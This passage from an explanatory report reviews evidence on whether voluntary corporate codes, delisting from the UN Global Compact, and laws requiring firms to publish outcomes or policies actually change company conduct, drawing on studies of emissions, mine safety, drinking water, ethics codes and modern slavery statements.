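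The Compact conceded in 2006 that a company that doesn't report may still be following the ten principles. The same problem applies to members that aren't businesses, which have had to report every two years since 2013. An article from Copenhagen Business School says that the Compact expelled more than 2,300 of them, and argues that the expulsions undercut the partnerships between companies and civil society that the Compact wants to encourage.

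### What delisting costs a company

A threat works only if the penalty would hurt, which it might for a large company. Estefania Amer ran an event study, which compares a company's share price after a piece of news with the price predicted from wider market movements. Shares in companies that failed to meet the Compact's reporting requirement returned an average of 1.6 percentage points less than predicted over five trading days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $160 million, far more than it costs to fill in a questionnaire.

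If investors punish silence so heavily, it's odd that any listed company stays silent. Managers may not expect the loss, or the lapse may coincide with other bad news, since a company in trouble may well stop writing sustainability reports. An event study can't fully separate the effect of the lapse from that of the other news. It also can't cover the small private firms that leave most often, because they have no share price.

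A delisted company might also lose customers. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) describe how some companies try to rely on suppliers that have joined voluntary programmes, because buyers find it hard to check working conditions and pollution themselves. A supplier to such a company has good reason to stay on the list. A local firm whose customers have never heard of the Compact loses little more than the right to use its logo.

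In any case, a firm can avoid all these costs by reporting, however badly it behaves.

### Whether members' conduct improved

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, and 42 of them joined the Compact. They used ratings from KLD, a firm that scored companies for investors interested in social responsibility. Each year, KLD scored each company 0 or 1 on every item in a set of strengths and a set of concerns.

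- Strengths were mostly programmes and policies, such as a recycling scheme or a written policy on human rights.
- Concerns were mostly problems, such as hazardous waste, large emissions, trouble with regulators, or a recent controversy over labour standards in the supply chain.

Berliner and Prakash treat KLD strengths as cheap for a company to change and KLD concerns as expensive. They cite earlier research in which environmental concerns were associated with a company's actual pollution and legal compliance, while environmental strengths were not. If membership changed practice, concerns should have fallen.

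Using difference-in-differences, Berliner and Prakash estimate that joining the programme added about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns to a company's record. This looks like decoupling, with members adopting more policies on paper while their costly problems got worse.

The result had the same direction in several other tests. Members were larger than most companies in the sample, so Berliner and Prakash compared each one with five non-members of similar size and profits. Concerns still rose, but by about a third less than in the main comparison, and by about half as much when the matched companies also came from the same broad sector. In a model designed for counts, joining raised concerns by about 18% and had no clear effect on strengths. The rise in concerns was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

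The most obvious objection is that large, well-known companies attract more attention. Over 80% of the ratings in the sample showed no concerns, perhaps because analysts and journalists had hardly looked at those companies. Before they joined, members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. If scrutiny of famous multinationals grew over the decade, their recorded problems would have increased faster than those of obscure companies, even if their conduct had not changed. That would violate the parallel trends assumption. The smaller estimates among matched companies suggest that something like this explains part of the result.

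Berliner and Prakash tested whether members' problems got more scrutiny than other companies' did, using a model that separates companies with no problems from companies that nobody had examined properly. They found no sign of this. But the model could not compare each company with itself over time, so it didn't rule out other lasting differences between members and non-members.

To deal with selection, they also used the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined, in the US and seven other countries. Because companies copy one another, this number should affect whether a company joins, and it should not directly affect the company's conduct. The resulting estimate for concerns was about five times as large as the main one, which is hard to believe. An industry-wide scandal could explain the difference, because it might push many companies to join and damage all their ratings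 at once.

The study is better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. Earlier, more favourable studies mostly measured other outcomes. Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell, for example, found in 2010 that among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely to have internal human rights policies. Berliner and Prakash note that this study did not measure conduct directly or correct for the kind of company that joins. Its result is also compatible with their own finding that members adopt more policies.

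However, these findings provide little evidence about the current delisting rule. Only four of the 42 members in the study were ever delisted for failing to report, and for most of the period a company could go years without reporting before the Compact removed it. Berliner and Prakash acknowledge that the stricter deadlines might have reduced shirking, and that the extent of any reduction was not yet known.

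### Other ways to deal with a lapse

The Science Based Targets initiative, which the Compact helped to found, checks companies' plans for cutting greenhouse gases. A company that announces a commitment to set a target has 24 months to submit one for approval. In March 2024 the initiative publicly marked the commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because the companies had missed this deadline. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were among them, so the removals made the news, unlike most delistings from the Compact.

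The rule is stricter than the Compact's in that the initiative has to approve a company's target, so a report of the company's own choosing isn't enough. But the initiative still penalises companies for failing to produce a document, not for failing to cut emissions. It removed the long-term net-zero commitments of Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, which kept their approved nearer-term targets, and the removals were not evidence that any of them was polluting more. Some codes lack even this kind of rule, including the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024.

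Investors that sign the UK Stewardship Code are asked to explain how they monitor and influence the companies whose shares they own. In 2016 the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that runs the code, tried grading nearly 300 signatories by the quality of their statements, and put more than 120 in the top tier. Asset managers in the bottom tier had to improve their statements or lose their signatory status.

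This gave signatories a reason to write better statements, but it may not have made them better investors. In his 2018 independent review of the regulator, John Kingman concluded that the code was "not effective in practice". He wanted it to focus on outcomes instead of policy statements, and thought the government should consider abolishing it if it continued to produce only boilerplate.

The regulator then made everyone apply again under a new version of the code, which took effect in 2020. Investors had to submit a report on what they had done and what came of it, and reapply every year to stay on the list. The regulator accepted 125 of 189 applicants in the first round. The list later grew to more than 250 names, so the strict entry test didn't permanently deter investors.

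This system is more demanding than the Compact's, because an investor can submit a report on time and still be rejected. In interviews for research that the regulator commissioned, investors described larger stewardship teams and other improvements. But they had an interest in presenting themselves well, and many investors were expanding such teams at the time anyway. The regulator also assessed the reports without auditing the conduct they described.

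Corporate emissions targets show what can happen when nobody keeps a list. In a 2025 paper, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets. Another 31% stopped mentioning their targets, so outsiders could not easily tell whether those companies had met them.

The press reported on only three of the companies that had missed their targets, and the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage. But companies had gained better coverage and better ratings when they first announced their targets. A company could therefore get most of the benefit at the start and face almost no consequences for missing its target or ceasing to report on it.

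These results support having a deadline and a public list. If somebody had been responsible for publishing the names of the 31%, those companies would have found it much harder to drop their targets quietly. But the companies that openly missed their targets also went unpunished. If a programme only forces firms to report, people may still ignore the failures it makes public.

### Whether a shorter list is a better one

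In 2011 UN inspectors criticised the Compact for lacking proper entry criteria and effective monitoring. Common Dreams (2011) reports that the Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies. That doesn't answer the criticism, because the Compact excluded companies for failing to report, not for their conduct.

A better defence of delisting, which the Compact's leaders made in both 2006 and 2008, is that it protects the members who take their promises seriously. In club theory, a place on the list is worth more when there are fewer free riders. Delisting could therefore also change practice by giving firms more reason to earn and keep a place.

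Delisting members for not reporting works only if those members behave worse than the rest. In a hypothetical programme with 100 members, 60 keep their promises and 20 are delisted for not reporting.

| Of the 20 silent members | Members left who keep their promises | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None keep their promises | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| 12 keep their promises, the same share as overall | 48 of 80 | 60% |
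| 16 keep their promises, for example small firms short of staff | 44 of 80 | 55% |

In the first case the list becomes more credible, in the second it only gets shorter, and in the third it becomes less credible. Nobody seems to know which case best describes the Compact. It seems plausible that members that don't report are somewhat worse on average, because a company that has done nothing has little to report. But a large company that behaves badly can easily pay someone to write its report, and this kind of member does the most damage to a programme's reputation.

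Delisting also conflicts with the reason the Compact gives for its low entry requirements. In 2010 its director, Georg Kell, explained that it let in companies with serious problems so that they could learn from others and improve. If that is the aim, small firms with little experience are the ones the Compact most needs to keep, yet it loses them most often. A programme could reduce this problem by asking small firms for a much shorter report or by helping them before delisting them.

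Delisting does not necessarily shrink a programme. In early 2012 the Compact said that new members significantly outnumbered the companies it expelled, and it said the same in 2013 and 2014. However, if most new members also join to use the logo and leave after a year or two, a programme can keep growing without influencing many firms for long.

### How to test the threat itself

Comparing members with non-members measures the effect of the whole programme, including its meetings, advice and the reputation it gives members. Share prices show how much a lapse costs a firm. Neither measures how the threat of delisting affects firms that stay in because of it.

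To find that out, a researcher would need some members to face a stronger threat than others for reasons they didn't choose. The Compact's rule changes come close to this. When it tightened its rules in 2009, companies' reporting deadlines depended on when they had joined, so the new rules would have started to matter for some sooner than for others. Two similar companies probably don't differ much just because one joined in March and the other in September of the same year. But the few months between their deadlines are a short time for a factory or a supply chain to change.

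The researcher would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the members' own reports, such as government records of pollution, injuries or violations. The measure would have to cover small private firms, because they are the most likely to be delisted. The study would also have to follow firms after they left. Otherwise, if the Compact delisted its worst polluters, average pollution among the remaining members would fall even if no firm polluted less.

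A programme could settle the question more cleanly by randomly giving half of its new members five months to make up for a missed report and the other half two years, then comparing their reporting and pollution after several years. If the firms with the shorter period reported more often but polluted just as much, the stronger threat of delisting would have changed only their reporting. The experiment would need thousands of firms, since most members report on time and the threat would make no difference to them.

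## Whether laws that make firms publish results change what they do

A law can make every firm of a certain kind publish its results, including firms that never joined a voluntary programme, while a programme can at most expel a member that doesn't report. Such laws do seem to change practice, though usually by modest amounts. The best studies estimate cuts of about 8% in greenhouse gas emissions, 13% in mining injuries and a third in drinking water violations that affect health. Some of these gains are smaller than they look, because firms can move pollution to sites that don't have to report. None of the studies shows that a disclosure law makes firms keep a promise they had already made.

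### How a published number could change conduct

The usual theory has four steps. Suppose a law makes factories publish their injury rates.

1. *A factory publishes its number.* This step fails if the factory can choose a flattering definition of "injury", or if nobody notices when it publishes nothing.
2. *Somebody compares the number with others.* This fails if factories count in different ways, or if the figures sit in a database that hardly anyone opens.
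3. *That person can do something about it.* A worker can look for a job elsewhere and an investor can sell shares. A household with only one water supplier can do little except complain.
4. *The factory expects this and improves first.* This fails if the managers don't know how to reduce injuries, if the improvement would cost more than the bad publicity, or if it's easier to fudge the number.

Each step depends on the one before, so a law can produce excellent data without changing what firms do. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) call the hoped-for result a "pillory effect", in which a firm cuts its emissions to avoid public shame.

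A disclosure law could also change what firms do even if no customer or journalist ever looked at the figures. A firm that has to measure something for the first time may discover a problem it didn't know about. It may also read its competitors' figures and find that they make the same product with much less waste. Or it may take the law as a warning that stricter rules are coming.

### Drinking water reports

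In 1996 the US Congress required community water systems to give their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The first reporting year was 1998. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it to their customers. Systems with at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

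*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities that had to mail their reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, the study also found a 40% to 57% fall in severe health violations.

The same researchers later extended the work to more than 46,000 water systems across the country. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) estimates that disclosure reduced health-based violations by about a third, and that the reduction lasted for at least four years. Most of the effect came from having to report at all. Mailing the report or posting it online may have added something, but those estimates were less robust. The results therefore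 don't strongly support the obvious interpretation that a mailed letter embarrasses a utility more than a newspaper notice.

It's also hard to see how customers could have caused the change. Nearly all the utilities are local monopolies, and half are publicly owned. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead calculate that even if every household switched to bottled water for drinking, the utilities would lose only about 3% of household water use. Political pressure would work better in some places than in others, but the effect didn't vary with customers' income, race or party. The researchers conclude that the utilities probably learned something from compiling the reports and improved their processes, although they couldn't observe what any utility did.

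Every community system had to prepare a report, so the national estimate seems to rely heavily on the change over time, which other requirements in the 1996 law may also have affected. Government auditors estimated in 2011 that states had correctly passed on only 76% of health-based violations to the federal database. This would bias the estimate if, for example, states became worse at passing on violations after 1998.

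Utilities can also avoid violations without making water safer. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some took extra water samples to keep the share testing positive for bacteria below the legal limit. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead couldn't test for this nationally because the records are on paper. They could test whether utilities had killed more microbes by adding more disinfectant, which creates less conspicuous by-products that may cause cancer. If utilities had done this, violations for by-products should have risen as violations for microbes fell, but the study found no sign of that.

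### Mine safety records that were already public

The mine safety study is especially useful because the law it examined made firms report information that was already public. Since 2000 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration has published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner must also file a separate notice within four business days, but by then the details have normally been on the government website for days.

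*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), a working paper published in a journal the following year, compared mines owned by the 151 affected firms with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. Both groups had public records before and after the law. The only difference was that investors now saw the first group's records in documents they already read, so any effect should come from the information becoming more prominent.

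At the affected mines, citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13%, compared with the other mines. The two figures are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Government inspectors issue the citations, so mines can't omit them. But if inspectors spent more time at the affected mines after the disaster and found fewer violations in each extra hour, the citation rate would fall even if safety stayed the same. The injury figure doesn't depend on inspection hours, but mines report their own injuries, and managers could discourage miners from reporting minor ones.

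The most serious objection is that the disaster that led to the law might also have led the press and the public to put more pressure on large listed companies. Christensen and colleagues looked for such an effect after two accidents in 2006, which killed 14 workers and led Congress to tighten the rules for every mine, and found that the two groups of mines responded alike. They also found no significant difference between the groups' trends from 2000 until the law took effect. These findings make the objection less plausible but don't rule it out.

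There is some direct evidence for the middle of the chain, where investors respond to what firms publish. When a firm filed a notice of imminent danger, its shares returned on average about 0.4 percentage points less than expected, or $4 million for a firm worth $1 billion. Mutual funds reduced their holdings in the quarters when firms filed these notices, and funds that advertised socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most. Investors also reacted more strongly to a citation when the firm had to file a notice about it than when it appeared only on the government's website. It seems that hardly anyone had been looking at the website, and that the second step in the chain failed until the same information appeared somewhere more visible.

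### Carbon reporting in Britain

Since late 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already available. Large industrial plants in Europe had to report their emissions under the European Union's carbon trading system, and anybody could look up a plant's figures. But to get a company's total, they had to work out which plants it owned and add up their emissions.

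Downar and colleagues compared emissions from 127 listed companies in Britain and 11 other European countries, using data from 2009 to 2018. They estimate that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions also fell by 10% relative to sales, so the companies weren't just producing less. Unlike most research on company emissions, the study used figures from both before and after the disclosure law that outsiders had verified and that were measured the same way throughout.

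The estimate is still quite uncertain. At company level, the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 12%, and that may be too narrow. Only about two dozen of the companies were British, and they all became subject to the law at about the same time, so anything else that affected British industry after 2013 could have contributed to the result. The researchers left out power stations because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for them in the same year. They couldn't exclude the effects of the law's other requirements, which made companies also write about the environment, human rights and the diversity of their staff.

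The estimates also vary with the data and method. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14% to 18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16% for the same law, partly using figures that companies had reported voluntarily. It seems fairly safe to say that emissions fell, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

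### Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States

The American programme provides a better test of why disclosure works, because it separated measurement from publication. Large industrial facilities had to start measuring their greenhouse gases in 2010 and reporting them to the EPA, but the agency didn't publish any figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. After publication, American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian emissions. The reported p-value implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 14%.

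Measurement alone seems not to have reduced emissions. Tomar found no significant fall when facilities began reporting privately to the agency, though he had to estimate the figures from before 2010 because nobody had measured most facilities' emissions. This counts against the idea that what gets measured gets managed. It is also somewhat at odds with the fourth step of the chain, because facilities knew from October 2009 that they would have to report, and if they feared exposure they had good reason to start cutting before 2012.

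Tomar argues that facilities learned from one another instead. The published data sometimes cover a single boiler or furnace, so an engineer at a cement works could see how much fuel a local rival was using. Facilities that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later cut their emissions more. This relationship appeared only when he calculated it from figures that were public at the time, not from newer figures that managers couldn't yet have seen. Differences in emissions within each industry also shrank by 20% to 31%.

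Fear of new laws probably contributed to the cuts, since they were larger at facilities whose senators favoured action on climate change. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The agency had never taken enforcement action under the programme either, although it could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

The main worry is the comparison with Canada, because fracking made natural gas more plentiful in the United States in these years, and a factory that switches from oil to gas emits less carbon dioxide. Tomar allowed for regional gas prices, which should deal with much of the problem.

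The results also depend on whether researchers look at facilities or whole firms. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied firms under the same programme and found that they improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but did not reduce their total emissions by more than unaffected firms did. The effect on the climate depends on total emissions, which a growing firm may not reduce even as its intensity improves. Firms can also have emissions at sites outside the programme.

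### China's reporting mandate

In 2008 China began requiring some listed companies to publish reports on their social responsibility. According to *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the rule applied to companies in the Shanghai exchange's corporate governance index and the Shenzhen 100 index. It didn't require them to spend anything on good works.

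*The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that companies became less profitable after they were required to report on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities most affected by the mandate. Reporting alone costs little, so these results suggest that the companies spent money on reducing pollution.

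But the pollution figures are for cities, so they can't show which companies made the cuts. The period studied, 2006 to 2011, also includes the global financial crisis, which may have affected large listed companies differently from others. And China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 already had a target of cutting national sulphur dioxide emissions by 10%. If officials pushed hardest for cuts in industrial cities with many of the affected companies, some of the fall in pollution attributed to the mandate could be due to the plan.

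### Reported reductions and real ones

A firm can improve a published number by changing either its practice or its reporting. Some of the studies are more exposed to this problem than others because their figures come from different sources.

| Law | Estimated change | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| US drinking water reports | About a third fewer health-based violations | Utilities' own samples, passed on by the states |
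| US mine safety disclosure | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Inspectors for citations, mines for injuries |
| UK carbon reporting | About 8% lower emissions | Companies, with outside verification |
| US greenhouse gas reporting | 7.9% lower emissions | Facilities, which certify their own reports |
| China's social responsibility reports | Less wastewater and sulphur dioxide | Totals for whole cities |

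Most research on environmental codes relies on the Toxics Release Inventory, an American database of toxic emissions. Tomar notes that it is probably the most studied pollution disclosure rule and that researchers credit it with a large fall in toxic emissions. It seems to have worked roughly as the theory predicts. Journalists and environmentalists singled out the worst polluters in the data, which gave firms a good reason to avoid the top of the list.

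Plants report their own releases, and the law allows them to make reasonable estimates instead of installing monitors. Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes of a solvent and reports 100. The next year it emits 95, but it also adopts a different formula for estimating leaks and reports 70. The database shows a fall of 30%, although emissions fell by only 5%. The plant needn't have lied, because the new formula may be as defensible as the old one. A plant can also stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than the threshold amount, even though it still releases some.

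Researchers can check for this by measuring pollution in the air. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared emissions reported to the inventory with concentrations recorded by the EPA's own monitors. The monitors did not always record the large falls that plants reported. They also pick up pollution from cars and smaller firms, so the two sets of figures would never match exactly. Still, the fall in reported emissions probably overstates the effect of disclosure.

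The inventory also has no figures from before the law, because reporting began with it. This makes it much better for comparing groups of plants than for measuring what disclosure itself achieved. Studies of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, use it to compare members with non-members. Their results hold up if both groups misreported to the same extent, but would understate the code's benefits if it made members count their emissions more honestly.

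### Moving the problem elsewhere

Even an accurate figure can mislead if it covers only part of what a firm does. The American greenhouse gas reporting programme mostly applies to facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and many power companies own plants both above and below that threshold. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that plants subject to the programme reduced their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7%. But companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions towards the ones that didn't have to report. At some small exempt plants, emissions rose by at least 25%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

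In an invented example, a company has a large plant that emits 100 units and an exempt one that emits 20.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, published | 100 | 93 | −7% |
| Small plant, unpublished | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Whole company | 120 | 118 | −1.7% |

The public sees a fall of 7%, but most of it reflects a shift elsewhere. In a later version of the power plant study, the reduction no longer held across whole firms.

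Electricity companies can shift production more easily than companies in most industries, because they can run one power station more and another less without customers noticing. Tomar left power stations out of his study and found that the cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily relocate, such as cement, which suggests that the facilities weren't just moving production abroad. Downar and colleagues had no data on plants outside Europe, so they couldn't rule out that British companies had moved production there.

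A law that makes firms publish results on one subject may also lead them to neglect others. During a national campaign against poverty, the Chinese government made some firms disclose what they had contributed. Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024) found in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* that these firms gave more to poor areas but also polluted more. Pollution rose more among firms that were short of money, which would make sense if they cut spending on pollution control to pay for the donations. The drinking water study is reassuring about such trade-offs, but it checked only one.

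### What it costs firms

After the law, miners at the affected coal mines produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Christensen and colleagues interpret this as the cost of working more safely. Chinese companies also became less profitable. But neither of the two main carbon studies found a significant change in gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, although Tomar found that American firms increased their investment by about 2.5% of their assets.

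These costs are a fair objection to disclosure laws, and legislators have to weigh them against the benefits. They also support the studies' finding that firms changed their practices, because firms that had only made their reports look better would have had no reason to slow down work in a mine or buy new equipment.

### Whether disclosure makes a pledge bind

None of these studies tests a voluntary pledge and a disclosure law together. They show that firms change what they do when they have to publish results, whether or not they promised anything. A utility that reduced its violations after 1998 was obeying water standards that had always been compulsory. To find out whether disclosure makes firms keep their pledges, a researcher would need to compare the law's effect on firms that had made a relevant promise with its effect on similar firms that hadn't.

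The closest evidence comes from Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, which compares British companies that were already reporting their emissions voluntarily with voluntary reporters in other countries, before and after the 2013 law. The British companies cut their emissions by 11.8% relative to the others. This is surprising because the law made them publish little that they weren't already publishing.

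Grewal's explanation is that companies already reporting voluntarily learned how they compared with the rest once the law made others report. A company with the third-lowest emissions of ten volunteers might think of itself as a leader, then find that it ranks twentieth of 40 when 30 more companies have to report. Companies whose ranking fell made larger cuts afterwards, especially if they thought their emissions could damage their reputation. So a disclosure law can put pressure even on companies that already reported.

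This is encouraging for voluntary codes, but a company that reports its emissions hasn't necessarily promised to reduce them. The study also relies on the companies' own figures, although Grewal checked whether changes in reporting could explain the result. The Chinese study is even less useful here because it excluded firms that had reported voluntarily before the mandate.

Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other firms, even though their emissions were public in the Toxics Release Inventory the whole time. This is a reason to doubt that mandatory disclosure makes voluntary codes work. The results of the 33/50 programme, which set targets for chemicals in the same database, look somewhat better. Disclosure seems most likely to help a code when the law makes firms publish exactly what they promised to change, but this is a guess from two programmes that differed in many other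 ways.

### The law in 2026

Lawmakers have recently cut back outcome disclosure in some places and extended it in others. The largest cutback is in the European Union. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, passed in 2022, would eventually have required around 50,000 companies to report on their environmental and social record, including policies and measured results. Businesses complained about the cost. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a yearly turnover above €450 million, which exempts most of the companies originally covered.

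The rules still apply to the largest companies, so they may cover a good share of corporate emissions. But if firms improve partly by comparing themselves with their peers, as the British and American studies suggest, these companies will have fewer peers to learn from. Because the new threshold applies to companies, and not to plants as the American one does, it is harder for a company to hide emissions by moving them between its own plants. It could still sell its dirtiest plant to a smaller firm that doesn't report.

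In the United States, the SEC adopted a rule on climate disclosure in March 2024 but suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits, and a year later it stopped defending the rule in court. By contrast, a 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions, starting in 2026.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the greenhouse gas reporting programme for most of the industries it covers. Repeal would remove the main source of emissions figures for most factories, so researchers would lose the data they need to test whether emissions rise once publication stops, as they should if publication had been holding them down.

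## Whether laws that make firms publish their own policies change what they do

There is little good evidence that laws requiring firms to publish their own policies change what firms do, though they produce a lot of documents. The most encouraging result comes from a Californian law on supply chains. Suppliers to the firms it covered seem to have treated workers better afterwards. Reviews of similar laws in Britain and Australia found little sign of such improvement, and by 2026 both governments were planning to add penalties.

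### A standard that the firm writes itself

A mine that has to publish its safety policy can choose how specific to make it. It can write "we inspect every roof support daily", which outsiders can check, or "we take safety seriously", which almost any mine could claim. If it had to publish its injury rate instead, it couldn't choose the number, at least if it counted honestly. Policies are also harder to compare than injury rates, because somebody has to read every policy, while anybody can rank 50 injury rates in a minute.

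The main policy disclosure laws leave firms different amounts of freedom.

| Law | What the firm publishes | Who decides what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Section 406 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Its ethics code for top executives, and any exceptions it grants | The firm, within a broad definition |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Whether it follows each provision, or why not | A regulator writes the provisions and the firm writes the explanations |
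| Section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act | Steps it has taken against slavery | Almost entirely the firm |
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | Its efforts on five topics | The law sets the topics and the firm decides how much to do |
| Australia's Modern Slavery Act | Its risks of slavery and what it does about them | The law sets the topics and the firm decides how much to do |

Most of these laws require a firm to publish its policy but not to follow it. California's SB 53 is unusual in requiring the largest AI developers to do both. A firm that ignores its own policy may still face legal action, but usually under another law, such as one against misleading consumers or investors.

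### Ethics codes after Enron

Section 406 was a response to the fraud at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron's board had allowed its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to own entities that did business with the company. Congress required disclosure instead of banning such conflicts of interest. As Best, Carlson and colleagues explain in *Disclosure of Codes of Ethics for Senior Officers*, it told the SEC to make every public company reveal whether an ethics code covers its top finance executives and, if none does, why. A company must also disclose any change to the code and any waiver that lets somebody depart from it. The SEC extended the rule to chief executives.

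The first part of the rule seems to have worked. Rodrigues (2009), in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, reports that the legal scholar Joshua Newberg found no company that had chosen to explain why it had no code. But the New York Stock Exchange also required its listed companies to adopt one, so section 406 can't be the only reason companies have codes.

The disclosure of waivers was supposed to alert investors to conflicts of interest like Fastow's at Enron, but companies have disclosed hardly any. In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller examined 200 randomly chosen companies and found a total of one disclosed waiver in five years. To check whether there had been more to disclose, they compared this record with filings in which companies have to list deals with their own insiders. They identified 33 instances in which a company appeared to have broken section 406. In another 70, the company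 had avoided breaking the law because its code was too weak to forbid the sort of conflict that Enron had allowed.

American public companies filed only 36 waivers of their own codes with the SEC in six years, and share prices generally didn't react. The number of waivers is probably higher, because a company can post one on its website instead of filing it. The filed waivers were mostly trivial. Rodrigues looked at the four from the first half of 2007. Three let executives trade or give away shares at times when the code forbade it, and the fourth covered the use of a private plane that company insiders partly owned.

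One reason for the low number is that lawyers settled on a narrow meaning of "waiver". Suppose a code bans deals between the company and its executives unless independent directors approve them as fair. The directors' approval of a deal could be a waiver of the code or simply an application of it. According to Langevoort's *Placebo Statutes?* (2010), an American Bar Association committee told the SEC in 2002 that such an approval is not a waiver and asked it to say so in the rule, but the SEC stayed silent. Langevoort suspects that the narrow reading then spread quickly among securities lawyers, and he knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged it.

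Langevoort agrees that section 406 achieved little, but he blames Congress's poor drafting more than the lawyers. He also disputes that a sound ethics code has to forbid every deal with an insider, since state company law normally allows fair deals that disinterested directors have approved. If he is right, many of the 70 weak codes may have been ordinary.

*Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers* (2016) found a more favourable result. It tracked companies that adopted a financial ethics code from 2005 and still had it in 2011. Their financial reporting improved after adoption, judging by restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. But the improvement is hard to attribute to the codes, because the same act made auditors review companies' internal controls, which should also have reduced mistakes in the accounts.

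### Comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code, written by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets out how listed companies should run their boards, pay their executives and manage risk. Companies don't have to follow its detailed provisions, but the UK Listing Rules require them to disclose and explain any departure, as Flockhart notes in *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. A company whose founder is both chair and chief executive, for example, can keep that arrangement if it gives its shareholders a reason. The FRC supports departures for which a company has a cogent explanation, according to its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024).

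The explanations have often been poor. The regulator's 2023 review found that companies had left some departures from the code unexplained, according to FM magazine's *Few companies reported to a consistently high standard*. Other companies said when they expected to comply but not why they hadn't, or used boilerplate that would fit any firm. The FRC (2025) later reviewed 100 listed companies and found that those reporting departures increasingly gave clear reasons specific to their circumstances.

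A high rate of compliance can also be misleading. The FRC has acknowledged that investors, companies and their advisers tend to treat any departure from the code as suspicious. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and their reports reveal little about how the companies are run.

Still, the code has probably changed some practices. Fewer companies departed from it in 2024, and ISS's *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) attributes this mainly to more companies bringing directors' pension contributions into line with those available to the workforce, as one provision asks. Companies have to change what they pay to do this, not just reword a policy. But the case is unusually favourable, because an outside body wrote the provision, it is specific enough for anybody to check, and large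 investors had been campaigning on the same issue.

### Slavery statements in Britain and Australia

Section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives companies much more freedom. A company doing business in the UK with a worldwide turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what it has done to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. If it has done nothing, it can comply by saying so. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* points out that the law specifies very little about a statement's content and sets no deadline for publishing it. The only sanction is a court order that a minister can seek, and Linklaters wrote in *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties* that it was not aware of any minister ever having used this power.

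The campaign group Business & Human Rights Resource Centre assessed more than 16,000 statements over five years and found, in *UK Modern Slavery Act*, that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply with the law. An official review put the figure at over a third of eligible firms. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* reports that businesses and campaigners broadly agreed that non-compliance and the poor quality of many statements were caused by the lack of enforcement and penalties, and by confusion about what firms had to report.

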